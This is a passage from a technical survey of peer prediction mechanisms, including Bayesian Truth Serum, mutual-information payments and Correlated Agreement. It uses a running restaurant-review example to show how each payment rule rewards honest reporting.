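The participants may know the prior, and their forecasts can reveal it. In the first city, an honest peer who had a good meal reports "yes" and forecasts that 85.4% of others will do the same. In the second city, an honest peer who had a good meal also reports "yes" but forecasts 66.7%. The two people who both put 2/3 on a peer's "yes" therefore have different beliefs about the peer's whole message, which includes both the report and the forecast, so the equal-beliefs proof no longer applies.

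Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum uses this extra information. Each person i gives a report xᵢ and a forecast qᵢ of how often others will give each answer. The designer picks another person j at random and calculates the share f(x) of the remaining people who reported each answer x. As Schoenebeck and Yu restate it in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, the payment is

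[log qᵢ(xⱼ) − log f(xⱼ)] + α[log f(xᵢ) − log qⱼ(xᵢ)], with α > 1.

The first bracket is a score for the forecast. Person i cannot affect f(xⱼ), and the rest of the bracket is the logarithmic scoring rule, which rewards an honest forecast. The second bracket, the *information score*, is positive if i's answer is more common than j predicted.

To see why this rewards honesty, suppose that 23 out of every 26 restaurants are good. Each diner likes a good restaurant with probability 0.88 and a bad one with probability 0.36, independently of the others. These numbers reproduce the original table of 0.70, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.06. In a bad restaurant, 64% of a large crowd reports "no", far more than diners forecast after either a good meal (14.6%) or a bad one (33.3%), so a "no" earns a high information score. In a good restaurant, only 12% report "no", so a "no" earns a negative score.

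Diners don't know which kind of restaurant they are in, but the meal is evidence. After a bad meal, the probability that the restaurant is bad is 41%, and after a good meal it is 5%. With natural logarithms and everyone else honest, the expected information scores are:

| | Report "yes" | Report "no" |
|---|---|---|
| After a good meal | 0.021 | −0.234 |
| After a bad meal | −0.254 | 0.214 |

The designer does not need to know these probabilities. Besides a common prior, the theorem assumes that the participants' signals are independent draws from one distribution given the hidden state, and that the number of participants tends to infinity. As Zhang and Chen note, the number needed in practice depends on the prior, so the designer cannot know whether there are enough participants.

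The guarantee also depends on the crowd's honesty. If everyone else reports "yes" but still forecasts some "no" answers, then f(no) = 0 and the information score for an honest "no" is minus infinity.

### Smaller groups

Witkowski and Parkes (2012), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, made the idea work for any group of three or more people answering a yes-or-no question. They combine it with the shadowing method, using another participant's forecast as y. Suppose Alice forecasts Chloe's report, and the designer wants to learn Bob's signal. The designer raises Alice's forecast of "yes" slightly if Bob reports "yes" and lowers it slightly if he reports "no", then gives Bob the quadratic score of the adjusted forecast against Chloe's report.

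In the example, if Alice had a good meal, an honest forecast is 0.854. Also knowing Bob's signal would raise it to 0.869 if he had a good meal or lower it to 0.765 if he had a bad one. If Alice had a bad meal, the forecast is 0.667, and Bob's signal would raise it to 0.765 or lower it to 0.470. So whatever Alice's signal was, Bob's honest report moves the forecast in the right direction. The quadratic rule rewards the forecast nearest the true belief, so Bob does best by reporting honestly even if he doesn't know Alice's signal. The participants must still share a prior under which one good meal makes another more likely. If Chloe always says "yes", moving the forecast up always pays Bob more, so honesty isn't dominant.

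Radanovic and Faltings extended the approach to more than two answers with a version of the 1/p mechanism. It pays the agent only for matching the peer's answer, and the payment is one divided by the probability that the peer forecast for that answer. Let P(x|s) be the probability that a peer has signal x when the agent has signal s, and suppose that everyone shares these probabilities. An honest agent matches with probability P(s|s) and earns 1/P(s|s) for a match, which averages to 1. Reporting x instead earns P(x|s)/P(x|x) on average. This is less than 1 if a peer is more likely to have signal x when the agent has x than when the agent has any other signal.

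The diners meet this condition. A lie earns 0.667/0.854 = 0.78 after a bad meal and 0.146/0.333 = 0.44 after a good one. The mechanism works for two or more people, but Frongillo and Witkowski point out that its payments have no upper limit, since a peer may forecast a probability close to zero. And if the peer always says "yes", an honest "no" earns nothing. *Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2014) later removed the extra condition on beliefs and allowed signals such as measurements on a continuous scale. According to Schoenebeck and Yu, this newer mechanism divides the scale into intervals, needs very complex reports, and still assumes that participants are interchangeable.

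### Participants who disagree about the prior

In all of these mechanisms, one person's forecast helps to set another person's payment, which is why the participants must share a prior. Witkowski and Parkes avoid this requirement by asking each person for two forecasts, one before the experience and one after. Before a meal, a diner might put the probability that a peer will report "yes" at 0.82, then lower it to 0.667 after the meal turns out to be bad. The designer infers a "no" from the drop and never asks for the signal directly.

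The agent's payment is the sum of two proper scores, one for each forecast, measured against the signal that the designer infers from the peer's forecasts. The signal inferred from the agent's own forecasts affects only other people's payments, so the agent has no reason to manipulate it. Each person can have a private prior that nobody else needs to know, but everyone must agree that one person's good experience is evidence that others are more likely to have one.

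People must give the first forecast before the experience, because the second forecast alone would not reveal the signal. As in the two cities, the same belief can follow a good experience or a bad one. A travel site can collect the first forecast at booking, but a restaurant site may only hear from people after they have eaten. The method also works only when there are two possible signals.

Witkowski and Parkes shortened the second step by asking for the signal and moving the diner's earlier forecast up or down by δ. This gives the diner a reason to distort the earlier forecast. With δ = 0.1 and a true belief of 0.82, the best first report is 0.788. Their final mechanism makes this adjustment for the diner, so that honesty is optimal in both steps. The simpler question requires the designer to know a lower bound on how much the signal changes anyone's belief, because δ must be small enough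 to work for everyone.

Both versions need an honest peer. If the peer's forecasts always rise, whatever the meal was like, the agent should forecast "yes" with certainty both before and after eating.

### Three people and an expert

Zhang and Chen's *knowledge-free* mechanism gives up private priors but places few restrictions on how the signals are related. In rough outline, with three people, Chloe reports a signal, Alice sees it and forecasts Bob's report, and Chloe and Alice each receive a score for that forecast. The designer needs no prior, because Alice does the calculation that Miller and colleagues left to the designer. If Chloe lies, Alice's forecast is wrong on average and Chloe earns less. The three take turns in these roles.

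The participants must share a prior, but Bob may be much harder to please than Chloe. Chloe's signal must also tell Alice something about Bob's that Alice doesn't already know, a condition that Zhang and Chen call *second-order stochastic relevance*. This condition fails, for example, if Alice and Bob always have the same signal, because Alice can then predict Bob's report perfectly and nothing Chloe says can improve her prediction. Zhang and Chen left open whether a designer who doesn't know the prior can cover every case of ordinary stochastic relevance.

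Honesty is an equilibrium here, but another equilibrium may pay more. This is more than a theoretical concern. Schoenebeck and Yu cite an online experiment by Gao and colleagues in which participants in a mechanism of Miller and colleagues' type coordinated on the best-paid reports instead of answering honestly. To remove the temptation, Schoenebeck and Yu ask Alice for two forecasts of the target's report t: an initial forecast Q, and an improved forecast Q⁺ after seeing the source's report. Bob and Chloe report first, and chance then decides which of them is the target and which is the source. Schoenebeck and Yu propose two sets of payments:

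| Role | Rewarding the source | Rewarding the target |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | log Q(t) + log Q⁺(t) | log Q(t) + log Q⁺(t) |
| Target | 0 | log Q⁺(t) − log Q(t) |
| Source | log Q⁺(t) − 3 log Q(t) | −2 log Q(t) |

In the source version, the source can affect only Q⁺, and an honest report makes that forecast as accurate as possible. The target version is less obvious, because it pays people for giving the answer that somebody else has come to expect. It works because of an identity. Let a, b and c be the signals of the expert, the target and the source. Then

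P(b | a, c) / P(b | a) = P(c | a, b) / P(c | a).

The left side is the factor by which the source's signal changes the forecast of the target's signal, and the right side is the factor by which the target's signal would change a forecast of the source's. The target therefore earns as much as if the designer used the target's report to predict the source's signal and paid for the improvement under a logarithmic rule. Lying would make that prediction worse. In the diner example, a target who had a bad meal expects to earn 0.045 from an honest report and −0.048 from a lie.

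This reversal requires the logarithm. In the 2023 journal version, Schoenebeck and Yu give an example with three answers in which, under the quadratic rule, the target would earn 0.0878 by being honest and 0.0990 by reporting the second answer instead of the first.

Both sets of payments add up to 2[log Q⁺(t) − log Q(t)]. If the expert forecasts honestly, the average total is twice the amount of information the source's report adds about the target's, and distorting either report cannot increase it. Schoenebeck and Yu prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium with a higher total payment than every other equilibrium except relabellings. They assume a common prior, second-order stochastic relevance for every assignment of roles, and a positive probability for every combination of signals.

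The comparison with other equilibria does not rule out collusion. Three friends who share their earnings could do better by cheating, because an expert who deliberately gives a terrible initial forecast loses money but raises the group's total. Honesty is also not a dominant strategy, because if the expert always raises the forecast of "yes" after hearing from the source, the target should always report "yes".

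Forecasting also takes more effort than answering yes or no. Schoenebeck and Yu ask for only a single probability from the expert and a signal from each of the other two. But with forecasts, the designer doesn't have to find a batch of similar questions, and the expert can use knowledge that the designer lacks. Schoenebeck and Yu give the example of a reviewer who likes a paper on an unpopular topic. A mechanism that learns from papers on all topics how reviewers agree may predict this reviewer's rating badly, whereas a human expert can take the topic into account.

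## Rewarding statistical dependence between reports

If people answer many similar questions, the designer can see how two people's reports vary together. Kong and Schoenebeck proposed the *Mutual Information Paradigm*, which pays each person according to how strongly their reports depend on a peer's, using a measure of dependence that misreporting can't increase. To their knowledge, the mechanisms they built on it were the first in peer prediction to make honesty a dominant strategy.

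Suppose for now that the designer knows the joint distribution W of the two people's reports, as if there were infinitely many questions. The designer still doesn't know the prior U or the strategies that turned U into W.

### Two requirements and a short proof

Let D(W) be the measure of dependence. It has to meet two requirements:

- *Zero at independence.* D(W) = 0 if the two people's reports are unrelated.
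- *Data processing inequality.* Altering one person's reports without looking at the other's never increases the measure, so D(T W) ≤ D(W) and D(W Sᵀ) ≤ D(W) for all channels T and S.

Kong and Schoenebeck also require D to be symmetric and nonnegative. Aznag and colleagues drop symmetry, which makes no sense when the two agents have different alphabets, and point out that nonnegativity is redundant. Either agent could ignore their signals and report at random, which would bring the measure to zero. Since altering reports can't increase the measure, it must have been at least zero before.

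Now pay both people D(W). If the agent uses T and the peer uses S, then

D(T U Sᵀ) ≤ D(U Sᵀ) ≤ D(U).

The three terms are the payments when both people use their chosen strategies, when the agent switches to honesty, and when both are honest. The first inequality is the data processing inequality for the agent, applied to W = U Sᵀ. Because it holds for every S, honesty is at least weakly dominant. The second is the same inequality for the peer. Together they imply truth-monotonicity, and no combination of strategies pays more than when both people are honest.

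With more than two people, the designer compares each person with a randomly chosen peer. The expected payment is then an average of terms like these, and the inequalities hold for each term. The proof requires people to choose their reports separately. If two diners discuss their signals first, the agent's report can depend on the peer's signal, and a channel no longer describes it.

### Shannon mutual information and its relatives

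To measure dependence, compare W with what it would be if the same two people's reports were unrelated. Let P be the matrix whose entry P(x, y) is the probability that the agent reports x times the probability that the peer reports y. *Shannon mutual information*, named after the founder of information theory, is

Σ W(x, y) log [W(x, y) / P(x, y)],

summed over all pairs of reports. It is zero exactly when W = P. It also equals the average improvement in the logarithmic score of a forecast of the peer's report once the forecaster learns the agent's report.

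Kong and Schoenebeck use a wider family, *f-mutual information*:

Σ W(x, y) f(P(x, y) / W(x, y)),

where f is any convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = −log t gives Shannon's measure. Choosing f(t) = |t − 1| gives the *total variation* measure, which is the sum of |W(x, y) − P(x, y)| over all pairs.

For honest diners, the entries of P are 0.6724, 0.1476, 0.1476 and 0.0324. Each differs from the matching entry of U by 0.0276, so the total variation measure is 4 × 0.0276 = 0.1104. If the agent reports half of the "no" signals as "yes", each difference shrinks to 0.0138. The table compares these payments with output agreement when the peer is honest. Shannon's measure is calculated with natural logarithms.

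| Payment rule | Agent is honest | Agent turns half of "no" into "yes" | Agent always reports "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Total variation | 0.1104 | 0.0552 | 0 |
| Shannon | 0.0154 | 0.0068 | 0 |

The half-dishonest channel also describes a diner who tastes the food at half of the restaurants and reports "yes" at the rest. The diner saves half the effort but loses half the payment under total variation, and more than half under Shannon's measure. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that under any f-mutual information, someone who works on a fraction of the questions and guesses on the others earns at most that fraction of the full payment, so it is best to work on all of the questions or none if each takes the same effort.

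### Why misreporting lowers these measures

A channel changes W and P in the same way. When the agent reports "yes" for some "no" signals, part of each "no" entry moves into the "yes" entry of the same column in both matrices. In the example, the new entry for an agent's "yes" and a peer's "no" is 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15 in W and 0.1476 + 0.0162 = 0.1638 in P. The ratio P/W for this entry is now 1.092, the average of the two old ratios, 1.23 and 0.54, with weights 0.8 and 0.2.

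A convex function's value at an average is never more than the average of its values. Here −log 1.092 is −0.088, while the weighted average of −log 1.23 and −log 0.54 is −0.042. The same inequality holds for every entry that mixes several old ones, so the total can't rise.

If f is strictly convex, as −log t is, the total falls whenever the channel mixes entries with different ratios. To make honesty strictly better, Kong and Schoenebeck assume a *fine-grained* prior, in which no two entries of the matrix have the same ratio. The diners' prior is not fine-grained, because "yes, no" and "no, yes" both have the ratio 1.23. But the assumption is stronger than necessary. The agent's channel only mixes entries in the same column, and if two signals lead to different beliefs about the peer, their ratios differ in at least one column. So if the peer is honest and every pair of signals has positive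 probability, stochastic relevance is enough to make honesty strictly better than every strategy except relabellings.

Total variation is not strictly convex. This makes no difference with two answers, but it can with three. Suppose two people rate restaurants with this prior:

| | Peer: poor | Peer: good | Peer: excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: poor | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Agent: good | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
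| Agent: excellent | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

An agent who reports "good" for every excellent meal still earns 0.40 under total variation, the same as an honest agent. Both signals make the peer more likely to report "good" or "excellent" and less likely to report "poor", so the differences have the same signs in both rows and do not cancel when the rows are merged. With the same strategy, Shannon's measure falls from 0.112 to 0.094. This prior has a nonzero determinant, so total variation fails Kong's strictness clause here.

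Squaring the differences instead of taking their absolute values would be worse because it can reward misreporting. Kong gives an example in which the agent has three equally likely signals and the peer has two. The first and third signals lead to the same belief about the peer's signal, so reporting the first in place of the third loses no information about it. But it raises the sum of squared differences from 1/12 to 1/9, which increases the agent's payment by a third.

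### Older mechanisms in the same terms

Kong and Schoenebeck also use the framework to explain earlier mechanisms. In the quadratic scheme of Miller and colleagues, honest diners earn 0.715 on average, while a forecaster who knows only that 82% of meals are good would earn 0.705. The difference, about 0.010, is how much a diner's signal improves the expected score for forecasting a peer's signal, so it is a measure of the dependence between the two.

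This interpretation holds only if everyone is honest, because the designer keeps using the same payment table when the peer starts hiding bad meals.

The Bayesian Truth Serum avoids this problem in equilibrium, because participants adjust their forecasts to one another's strategies. When everyone is honest, the average information score equals the Shannon mutual information between a diner's signal and the restaurant's hidden quality, given another diner's signal, which is 0.056 in this example. Kong and Schoenebeck use the data processing inequality to show that no other equilibrium has a higher average information score.

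### Every prior-independent rule rewards dependence

The framework shows that a suitable measure of dependence gives a truthful payment. Kong (2026) proves a converse. Let F(W) be the agent's expected payment under a fixed rule when the report pairs have distribution W. As in the proof that honesty under every prior implies dominance, honesty is a best reply to an honest peer under every prior exactly when

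F(T U) ≤ F(U) for every U and T.

This is the data processing inequality for the agent. If unrelated reports also earn zero on average, F meets both requirements for a measure of dependence, at least on the agent's side. Designing such a rule therefore means choosing a measure of dependence.

The zero-payment condition excludes little of interest. As with an uninformative peer, the payment for unrelated reports must be the same whatever the agent does, so it can depend only on how often the peer gives each answer. Kong subtracts this amount from the total payment and shows that the remainder meets both requirements. Every rule that is truthful under all priors therefore pays a measure of dependence plus an amount the agent cannot influence, such as the ten-dollar bonus for each time the peer reports "yes".

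The converse does not constrain how the payment responds to the peer's reports. Kong and Schoenebeck's payment for improving a quadratic forecast is dominantly truthful for the agent, even though a dishonest peer can sometimes raise it. The converse also does not cover rules that need to work only for some priors, such as Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment for agreement beyond chance. That payment averages 0.0552 for honest diners, which is half of the total variation measure. If the peer swaps the two answers, it averages −0.0552, while total variation stays at 0.1104.

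### From a distribution to a sample

In practice, the designer has k pairs of reports instead of the distribution W. Kong and Schoenebeck's mechanism counts how often each pair occurs and puts these frequencies into the formula. They prove its guarantees for an infinite number of questions.

With few questions, the approach can pay more for guessing than for honesty. Suppose there are two questions and the designer uses Shannon's formula. If the agent and the peer both change their answer from the first question to the second, the frequencies show perfect dependence and the payment is log 2, or 0.693. Otherwise it is zero. When both are honest, both change their answer with probability 2 × (0.70 × 0.06 + 0.12 × 0.12) = 0.1128, so the agent earns 0.078 on average. An agent who tosses a coin instead of tasting the food changes their answer half the time, and an honest peer changes theirs with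 probability 0.2952. Both therefore change with probability 0.1476, and the coin-tosser earns 0.1476 × 0.693 = 0.102 on average.

With ten questions, honest reporting earns 0.072 and tossing a coin earns 0.059, although the true values are 0.0154 and zero. But no fixed number of questions ensures that honest reporting earns more in every population. If a diner likes nearly every restaurant and the peer is harder to please, the diner's honest reports almost never vary, so they earn almost nothing, while a coin toss still earns a positive amount.

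Formulas based on observed frequencies usually exaggerate dependence. According to *Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples* (2019), they can make independent variables look related. Approximations in Paninski's *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* (2003) imply an average overstatement of about 1/(2k) for two yes-or-no answers and a large number of questions k. At 32 questions, this is roughly as large as the honest diners' true value of 0.0154.

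Paninski also points out that the estimate of mutual information can be too low. If two people always agree, the mutual information between their answers equals the *entropy* of either person's answers, a measure of how unpredictable those answers are, and estimating entropy from observed frequencies gives too low a value on average. A designer who doesn't know the prior therefore can't correct the error by subtracting a constant.

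The designer needs an *unbiased estimator*, a quantity computed from the k pairs of reports whose average over all possible samples equals D(W) for every W. A single payment can be far from D(W) without weakening the incentive, because participants care about the average payment. The proof for the known distribution applies unchanged, and the designer never has to learn W.

Shannon mutual information has no unbiased estimator from a fixed number of samples. As Paninski explains for entropy, the expected value of an estimate from N samples is a polynomial in the probabilities, but the entropy formula contains a logarithm, which no polynomial matches everywhere. The same obstacle applies to mutual information. *Unbiased Estimators for Entropy and Class Number* (2014) constructs unbiased estimators for entropy that keep drawing samples for as long as necessary, but a review site would then have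 to ask its diners an unpredictable number of questions.

According to Kong, the other f-mutual informations have the same problem when the designer doesn't know the prior. For total variation, the problem is the absolute values. The designer can estimate W(yes, yes) − P(yes, yes) without bias from two questions, by scoring one if both people report "yes" on the first question and subtracting one if the agent reports "yes" on the first and the peer reports "yes" on the second. But total variation uses the absolute value of this difference, and the designer doesn't know whether the difference is positive or negative. Schoenebeck and Yu (2020), in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, learn the pattern of dependence from the reports and accept an approximate guarantee. An exact guarantee from a fixed number of questions requires a different measure, and Kong found that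 the determinant works.

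## Using a known or learned pattern of correlation

The absolute values in total variation make it hard to estimate, but a designer who knows which pairs of answers are positively correlated doesn't need them. With two possible answers, the designer only needs to know whether people's signals tend to agree. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) assumes that they do, and pays people for agreeing more often than they would by chance. A designer who doesn't know the pattern can try to learn it from the reports, but the guarantee is then usually only approximate.

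### Agreement beyond chance

The designer picks a restaurant that the agent and the peer have both rated, and pays the agent a dollar if their reports match. The designer also compares the agent's report on a second restaurant with the peer's report on a third, and deducts a dollar if these match. Opinions about unrelated restaurants match only by chance, so the deduction offsets the reward for agreement that people can reach without tasting the food.

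Honest diners match on the shared restaurant with probability 0.76 and on unrelated restaurants with probability 0.82² + 0.18² = 0.7048, so they earn 0.0552 on average. Two diners who always report "yes" earn nothing, because the deduction cancels every payment. An agent who reports half of their bad meals as good, and is paired with an honest peer, earns 0.79 − 0.7624 = 0.0276 on average.

With two answers, the expected payment is twice the determinant of the report matrix:

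2 det(T U Sᵀ) = 2 × det T × det U × det S.

Here det T is the probability that the agent reports "yes" after a good meal minus the probability of "yes" after a bad one. It lies between −1 and 1 and equals 1 for an honest agent. Honesty is therefore the best strategy whenever det U × det S is positive. If the peer swaps the answers, det S is −1 and honesty is the worst strategy, so it is not dominant. An honest agent then earns −0.0552, while an agent who also swaps earns +0.0552.

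Dasgupta and Ghosh designed the rule for crowd workers, who also have to decide whether to make an effort. In their model, each object has a true quality, high or low. A worker who makes an effort judges it correctly with probability p, and one who doesn't can only guess. If everyone is honest and equally able, the expected payment per question is proportional to

(2p − 1)² × P(high) × P(low).

Raising p from 0.6 to 0.8 multiplies the payment by nine. If nearly all the objects are high quality, even excellent workers earn almost nothing.

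Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honesty form an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more, even if workers differ in ability and vary their strategies between questions. They also consider trusted workers, who are honest and right more than half the time. If each question has any chance of going to a trusted worker, full effort with honesty is essentially the only equilibrium, even if the designer doesn't know who the trusted workers are.

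People must not know which questions the designer will use for the deduction. A diner who knew could report "yes" on the shared restaurant and "no" on the other. With an honest peer, this would earn 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 on average without tasting anything, more than ten times as much as honesty. Shnayder and colleagues therefore have the designer assign the questions' roles at random and show each person the questions in random order. They prove that a strategy that varies from question to question then earns the same on average as using the average of its channels on every question.

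### Correlated Agreement

With more than two answers, paying only for exact matches can encourage people to merge answers. Take the earlier prior for poor, good and excellent restaurants. Let Δ be the joint probability of each pair of signals minus the product of the two separate probabilities:

| | Peer: poor | Peer: good | Peer: excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: poor | 0.1000 | −0.0250 | −0.0750 |
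| Agent: good | −0.0250 | 0.0175 | 0.0075 |
| Agent: excellent | −0.0750 | 0.0075 | 0.0675 |

Under agreement beyond chance, honest people earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.185. If both report "good" for every excellent meal, they also earn the two entries of 0.0075, for a total of 0.20. Honesty is still an equilibrium, since neither person gains by being the only one to merge the answers, but it is no longer the equilibrium that pays the most.

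Shnayder and colleagues solve this with *Correlated Agreement*. The designer counts two reports as a match whenever their entry in Δ is positive, and subtracts chance matches as before. A "good" from one person now matches an "excellent" from the other, so the two have no reason to merge these answers. Honest people earn 0.20, the sum of the positive entries in Δ, which is half of the total variation measure.

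The proof of informed truthfulness is short. Suppose first that nobody randomises. Each entry of Δ then counts towards the expected payment either once or not at all. When both agents are honest, exactly the positive entries count, and no other selection has a larger sum. Random strategies can't do better, because they are averages of deterministic ones. If an agent always gives the same report, all the entries in a column count or none do. Each column of Δ sums to zero, so the agent's expected payment is zero, whereas honest agents have a positive expected payment.

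The designer needs to know only the signs in Δ. Participants don't need to know them, as long as they trust the designer to use the right ones. Participants may also differ in how accurately they judge restaurants, as long as every pair has the same pattern of signs.

When payments use only the signs, an agent can merge "good" and "excellent", which have the same signs in every column, without losing anything, as under total variation. Shnayder and colleagues found no such clusters of answers in roughly half of the 104 peer-grading questions they examined. They prove that when no entry of Δ is zero, if Correlated Agreement is not strongly truthful for a prior, neither is any other payment of this form that uses only the signs. For some priors, even complete knowledge of Δ isn't enough to make a payment of this form strongly truthful.

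Honesty is also not dominant. If the peer swaps "poor" and "excellent", an honest agent averages −0.15 and would do better to give every restaurant the same mark.

### Learning the signs from the reports

If the designer doesn't know the signs of Δ, Shnayder and colleagues propose splitting the questions at random into two halves. The designer estimates Δ from the reports on each half and uses the signs of that estimate to score the other half, so the reports on a question never affect the signs used to score them.

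People could still misreport on one half to influence the scoring of the other. But even if they could choose any table of zeros and ones, no combination of table and strategies would pay more than honest reporting with the correct signs. By the argument above, honest reporting with those signs already earns every positive entry and nothing else. So manipulating the table can gain them at most what honest people lose through mistakes in it.

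Those mistakes cost little. To get the sign of an entry wrong, the designer's estimate must be off by at least the size of the entry, so the loss from a wrong sign is never larger than the estimation error. Shnayder and colleagues use this to prove that for n possible answers, a number of questions of the order of

n³ log(1/δ) / ε²

is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, no combination of strategies then earns more than ε above honesty.

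Learning the signs also helps when peers are dishonest. If the peer swaps "yes" and "no", the designer sees that the diners' reports tend to differ and starts paying for differences. This in effect restores the absolute value, and with enough questions an honest agent again earns close to 0.0552. Honesty is therefore approximately dominant when the signs are learned accurately, whereas Correlated Agreement with known signs can punish honesty if the peer misreports.

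For the diners, the designer needs to learn only one sign. The estimate has the wrong sign about one time in fifteen with 100 pairs of honest reports, and less than one time in a hundred with 400 pairs.

The sign of the correlation is much harder to learn in some populations. Suppose an agent dislikes only 1% of restaurants. The peer dislikes 45% of the restaurants that the agent dislikes and 30% of the others, so their signals are positively correlated. The designer learns the sign from 20 questions. In 82% of cases, an honest agent reports "yes" every time, so the designer sees no correlation and pays nothing. In 17% of cases, the agent reports exactly one "no". The peer disagrees with it 55% of the time, and the designer then almost always concludes that the signals are negatively correlated. Over all cases, an honest agent loses about 0.00003 dollars on average, while an agent who always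 reports "yes" averages exactly zero.

The bound allows for this through ε, which must be smaller than the honest payment with correct signs to ensure that honesty beats always reporting "yes". That payment is 0.0552 for the original diners but only 0.003 for this pair. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, the bound is about 2,600 questions for the diners and 900,000 for this pair. A designer who doesn't know the prior can't tell which number applies.

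### What an approximate guarantee leaves open

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the peer is honest. If an agent hides a share s of the bad meals, the dependence between the reports falls by s × 0.0552, and so does the most that any learned table can pay on average. Honest reports earn at most 0.01 less than their ideal amount. Hiding more than about 18% of the bad meals therefore earns less than honest reporting, because 0.18 × 0.0552 is about 0.01. The guarantee does not rule out a profit from hiding fewer, but such a profit may not exist, and the agent would have to know a lot about the population and the designer's method to find it.

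The designer can't remove this uncertainty by paying more, because larger payments also multiply the possible gain from lying. Making ε smaller relative to the payments requires more questions, and halving it takes about four times as many.

The probability δ is a separate risk, the chance that the learning questions give a misleading picture of the population. People decide how to answer before they know whether this has happened, so they care about the average over both cases. Schoenebeck and Yu point out that if the expected payment can't exceed some amount B, ε and δ combine into a single possible gain of ε + Bδ.

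Whether people would act on a small possible gain depends on what else they care about. A student who slightly prefers to be honest will ignore a gain of a hundredth of a mark, but a company that runs thousands of accounts may act on a gain that small.

### Learning more than the signs

The signs don't distinguish a weak correlation from a strong one, which is why Correlated Agreement can't tell "good" from "excellent" in the example. Schoenebeck and Yu have the designer learn how much more often each pair of reports occurs than it would by chance. Let R(x, y) be the designer's estimate of this ratio. In the version based on Shannon mutual information, the agent earns

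1 + log R(x, y) − R(x′, y′),

where x and y are the two people's reports on a shared question, and x′ and y′ are their reports on two different questions.

With the same W and P as in the formula for Shannon mutual information, the expected payment is 1 + Σ W log R − Σ P R. With the correct ratio, R = W/P, this is exactly the Shannon mutual information of the reports. With any other R, it can't be larger. The reason is that log t is never more than t − 1. Setting t = RP/W gives

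Σ W log R − Σ W log(W/P) = Σ W log(RP/W) ≤ Σ P R − 1,

and moving the terms around gives the claim.

For the diners, the correct ratios are 1.041 for two "yes" reports, 1.852 for two "no" reports and 0.813 for a disagreement. With these ratios, honest diners average 0.0154. If the designer uses the second city's ratios, 4/3 for agreement and 2/3 for disagreement, honest diners average −0.0152. Wrong ratios can therefore make the average for honest reports negative, but they can never make the reports look more dependent, on average, than they are.

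Because its error is one-sided, this method has an advantage over putting observed frequencies straight into the formula for mutual information. A diner who tossed a coin earned 0.059 under that formula with ten questions. With this method, a coin-tosser averages zero or less whatever the designer has learned, because the reports are unrelated to the peer's. By the data processing inequality, no strategy can earn more on average than the mutual information of the true signals. If honest reports earn within ε of that limit, no one can gain more than ε by lying.

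The payment uses separate questions for learning and scoring, and two scoring questions are enough. For the number of learning questions, Schoenebeck and Yu prove a bound proportional to max(n², log(1/δ))/ε². This grows more slowly with the number of answers than the n³ for learned signs. But the bound also contains the factor 1/α⁴, where 2α is below the probability of the rarest possible pair of signals. For the diners, that probability is 0.06, so the factor exceeds a million. Rare pairs are a problem because a pair missing from the learning questions has an estimated ratio of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity.

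If the designer knows the general shape of the prior, the size of the alphabet may not matter. Schoenebeck and Yu give the example of drivers who report how long a route took. If the expected time is normally distributed across days, and each driver's time is normally distributed around it, the best scoring function is a quadratic with a few unknown coefficients. The designer can learn these even though a report can be any number. For families of this kind, the designer needs on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² questions, times a constant that depends on how complicated the family is.

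The main guarantee, approximate strong truthfulness, requires the designer's method to be accurate only when people report honestly. Approximate dominant truthfulness also requires the method to be accurate for the distributions that arise when people misreport. A method that assumes normal distributions may fail if a driver rounds every journey time to the nearest hour.

The same approach works with many workers. If most of them guess, pairing each worker with one random peer makes the payment for good work very small. Schoenebeck and Yu suggest training a machine-learning model to predict a worker's report from everyone else's, and using its predictions to compute the ratio. A diligent worker then benefits from the few other diligent workers without having to be paired with one of them.

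### Correcting for a peer's mistakes

When a question has a true answer that the designer can't see, the designer can treat the peer's report as an error-prone version of that answer. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2018) does this by adjusting a proper scoring rule so that an agent's average score against the peer's report equals the score the agent would have received against the true answer.

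Suppose diners forecast whether a restaurant is good, and let G and B be the scores of a forecast if the truth is "good" or "bad". As in the earlier example, an honest peer reports "yes" in 88% of good restaurants and 36% of bad ones. The designer pays

- (0.64 G − 0.12 B) / 0.52 if the peer reports "yes",
- (0.88 B − 0.36 G) / 0.52 if the peer reports "no".

The 0.52 is the difference between 0.88 and 0.36. In a good restaurant, the average payment is 0.88 times the first line plus 0.12 times the second, which equals G because the B terms cancel. In a bad restaurant, the average payment equals B. The diner's best forecast is therefore the same as if the designer knew the truth.

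The peer doesn't need to be honest for this to work. If the peer reports "yes" for half of the meals they found bad, the rates of "yes" become 94% and 68%, and the designer uses those rates in the formula. Honesty is therefore dominant as long as the designer knows how the peer's reports relate to the truth and those reports carry some information about it. If the peer always reports "yes", the two rates are equal and the formula divides by zero.

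When the designer has to estimate the rates from reports, truthfulness is only approximately dominant. Suppose the designer believes that the peer reports "yes" in 30% of bad restaurants instead of 36%. After a bad meal, a diner believes that the restaurant is good with probability 0.59, but the best forecast to report is 0.63. Under the quadratic rule, reporting 0.63 instead of 0.59 gains the diner 0.0036. Where people can report any probability, even a small error in the rates usually makes some small lie profitable. With a yes-or-no report, a small error often doesn't make lying profitable, because the only available lie is a large one.

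### Questions with known answers

A designer who already knows the answers to some questions can use them to check people directly. Dasgupta and Ghosh considered mixing such questions in with the rest, but concluded that the number needed to motivate every worker would waste much effort. Naman Goel and Boi Faltings's mechanism, Deep Bayesian Trust, gives known-answer questions to only a few workers. The designer measures these workers' accuracy, derives other workers' accuracy from how often their answers agree with those of the first group, and pays accordingly.

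For example, suppose half of the photographs in a collection show a bird, and each worker is equally accurate on photographs with and without one. Ann's accuracy a on the known photographs is 0.9. Ben sees none of those, but his answers match Ann's on 74% of other photographs. If their mistakes are independent and Ben's accuracy is b, they match with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Solving for b gives

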